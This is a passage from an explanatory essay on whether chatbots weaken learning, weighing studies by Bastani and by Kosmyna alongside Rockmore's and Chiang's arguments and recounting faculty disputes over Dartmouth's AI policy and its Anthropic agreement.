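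The forklift comparison is a good answer to the argument from calculators because it depends on the user's purpose. A warehouse worker would be foolish to refuse a forklift, since the aim is to move the load, but people lift weights in a gym for the exercise. The same distinction applies to calculators, so a teacher may ban them while children learn their times tables and allow them in a physics class. The comparison doesn't count against Luke Chang, because he wanted a better model of faces rather than practice in finding one.

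Chiang's weakest assumption is that writing essays builds general mental strength. Psychologists have had trouble showing that practice at one mental task improves performance on very different ones. Essay writing may mostly make people better at essays and closely related work, such as putting together an argument, though those skills would still be a lot to lose.

In a working paper on delegating prose, Fourie notes that advocates and critics can both be right because they are often talking about different things. Advocates point to measured gains in output and quality. Critics say that an author who delegates the writing may never acquire the ability that the finished text appears to demonstrate. To test Chiang's claim, researchers have to take the chatbot away and see what its users can do.

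### Two experiments on learning

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, ran an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. They randomly assigned whole classes to three groups. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam on the same material without help. During practice, one group had only its books and notes, another could use GPT-4 through an ordinary chat window, and the third used a tutor version. Teachers had supplied the tutor with solutions and common mistakes, and its instructions were to give hints without revealing the answer.

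| Help during practice | Practice score compared with books and notes | Exam score compared with books and notes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-4 chat | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT-4 tutor | 127% higher | no clear difference |

These changes are relative, so if pupils with books averaged 50 points on the exam, a score 17% lower would be 41.5. Many pupils with the ordinary chat had simply asked for the answers, and they didn't think they had learned less, which is close to what Socrates feared.

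The tutor prevented the harm, but pupils who used it did no better on the exam, despite doing more than twice as well in practice. The experiment also doesn't show whether the tutor's hints or its correct solutions helped, because the ordinary chat gave right answers only about half the time. Current models rarely fail at school mathematics, so pupils who copy from them would do even better in practice, but there is no obvious reason they would learn more. The exams came straight after practice, so they don't show how long the disadvantage lasts.

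For *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues asked 54 adults to write short essays in three sessions while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. A third used ChatGPT, a third used a search engine and a third had no help. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users couldn't correctly quote a sentence from their own essay, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. In the recordings, connections between brain regions were weakest in the ChatGPT group and strongest in the group that wrote unaided.

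For a fourth session, 18 participants returned and swapped conditions. Those who had used ChatGPT now wrote without it, and their brain connectivity was weaker than that of practised unaided writers. The researchers suggest that reliance on ChatGPT builds up a "cognitive debt".

The quotation result is not very surprising, because people remember sentences they composed better than sentences they pasted in. Forgetting someone else's wording also isn't the same as losing the ability to write. The fourth session is a closer test of whether using ChatGPT weakens mental skills, but it compares people writing alone for the first time in the study with people who had already done so three times. Less practice at writing alone could explain the difference, even if ChatGPT had no lasting effect. Each half of the swap also had only nine people. In a published comment, Milan Stankovic and colleagues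 criticised the sample size, the analysis of the brain recordings and inconsistencies in the reported results.

The Turkish experiment is therefore much better evidence than the other study, and it supports Chiang on the point that matters most for students, which is that help that improves their work can leave them less able. Neither study tests Rockmore's claim about freed capacity. A fair test would let chatbot users spend the time they saved on something else and measure what they learned from it. It would also have to run for years, since writing and print took generations to change how people think.

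### Why Rockmore discourages computers in class

Rockmore is more cautious as a teacher than in his historical argument. The Dartmouth Alumni Magazine reports that he discourages computers in his classroom. He accepts that chatbots may convey information more efficiently than people do and could take over lecturing, but he says they lack the empathy, spontaneity and intuition that students need from a teacher. "Oddly enough, we'll have to be more human," he told Hertog, reasoning that otherwise a machine could do the teaching just as well.

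He means that a teacher's main job may not be to convey information. A teacher can be a role model, a coach, or someone who makes unplanned connections between ideas, and he doesn't mind if students find his classroom "a little chaotic". Rockmore is himself moving the goalposts here, because once a machine can lecture, he picks out the parts of teaching that it can't yet do.

One of those parts, making impromptu associations that Rockmore thinks an algorithm can't conceive of, is a doubtful choice, because in his own essay on brainstorming, ChatGPT connected Chang's cartoonish faces with disentanglement when Chang hadn't. Being a role model is a better choice. A student who watches a mathematician get stuck at the blackboard and try something else learns how an adult handles being stuck, and a program that is never discouraged is a poor example of that.

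Discouraging computers in class is compatible with the argument about calculators, because a person can believe that AI will change thinking for the better and still want students to practise without it. But anyone who discourages computers there concedes Chiang's point that a classroom has a different purpose from a research project. On 21 September 2026, the Neukom Institute announced another piece by Rockmore, saying that as AI "presses harder on the academic enterprise", people might look to a place "where process is its own reward".

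Other Dartmouth teachers have responded differently to the same problem. Andrew Campbell, a computer scientist, now has students write code with pen and paper in exams, because "the temptation to cheat is just too great". Petra Bonfert-Taylor, an engineering professor, now focuses on teaching students to evaluate and repair what AI writes, rather than on how to write code. This matches the work many graduates will do, but someone who has never written a program will struggle to see what is wrong with one. Bonfert-Taylor also tried an AI tutor based on her course materials, and most students were enthusiastic. The Turkish pupils misjudged their own learning, which is a reason to check such enthusiasm against an exam.

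### The dispute over AI at Dartmouth

Many of Rockmore's colleagues object to AI in teaching, but their published complaints are about Dartmouth's policy, not his essays. Under its president, Sian Beilock, Dartmouth became the first Ivy League university to embrace AI across the institution, according to the magazine. It has its own chatbot, Dartmouth Chat, and a 2025 agreement with the AI company Anthropic gives the whole campus access to Claude for Education, a chatbot for universities.

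According to the magazine, a 2025 report by James Dobson, an English professor, found that 60 percent of Dartmouth professors doubted the benefits of engaging with AI and worried about its effects on students' education. The report, published by Dartmouth (2025), describes his year-long effort to identify opportunities for the college to embrace AI, which included conversations with dozens of faculty, staff and students. The figure shows that doubt is widespread, but professors can be sceptical for many reasons, and it doesn't measure how many of them would reject Rockmore's view of calculators.

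Much of the anger concerns consent. In *Valley News misrepresents AI at Dartmouth*, a letter to the local newspaper, Chee, Dirks and three other teachers of creative writing complain that the college made the deal without consulting the faculty. They also say that Anthropic had used books by 132 faculty members without permission, including 18 books by the five signatories. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, and Beilock is one of the authors whose work it used. Molly Geidel, who leads a faculty group against AI, calls it dishonest to take people's work and sell it back to their universities. When faculty interrupted a panel on the agreement, the provost, Santiago Schnell, replied that using AI in the classroom isn't mandatory. He also pointed out that a settlement isn't a finding of guilt.

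Rockmore's argument about mental skills doesn't address this complaint, and wasn't meant to. Print is a closer parallel than the calculator, which wasn't built from mathematicians' books. Early printers often reprinted authors' work without paying them. Society kept the printing press and eventually passed copyright laws, so a technology can be worth having even when its critics are right about how its owners behave.

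Geidel also rejects the idea that AI is inevitable, and says that not everything people call progress is good. Schnell answers that universities can't ignore a technology that won't go away, and that they need evidence about where it helps. Rockmore's examples from history could support Schnell's side, since writing and print did prevail. But a tool can spread without every classroom having to use it, as Rockmore's own classroom shows. Outside pressure is also a concern. New America's *Dartmouth College Went All-In on AI. Then Came the Tension* (2026) cites the policy analyst Sydney Saubestre, who told The Boston Globe that AI companies are in an "arms race" to supply campuses.

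Several critics want more teaching about AI and less dependence on it. Dobson takes the "AI fluency" in the college's agreements to mean knowing how to use the technology, and distinguishes it from "AI literacy", which includes a critical understanding of its drawbacks and dangers. The philosopher Susan Brison fears that AI will concentrate wealth and power, and that a culture of efficiency will remove the chance encounters that make life meaningful. Her regard for chance is close to Rockmore's view that the unpredictability of the human mind is an asset.

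Students also disagree with one another. In The Dartmouth, Eli Moyse criticised the spread of AI at the college after a professor unintentionally uploaded student work to Claude. Taneja (2026), in *Learning is Inconvenient. So is Changing How We Do It*, accepts that the upload was a mistake but disputes the lessons Moyse draws, and asks which parts of a college education are still worth protecting. Caroline Menna, a student who asked the college for clearer rules, told the magazine that she worries about finding out too late that a course had banned the help she used. Instructors could prevent this by following a faculty group's June 2026 recommendation that each of them state a clear policy, whether it permits AI or bans it.

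### The New York Times essay

The New York Times published Rockmore's opinion essay "We Didn't Build the Atomic Bomb This Way" on 3 July 2026. It is about the role of the United States in advancing AI research and innovation, according to the Neukom Institute's *Dan Rockmore in The New York Times*.
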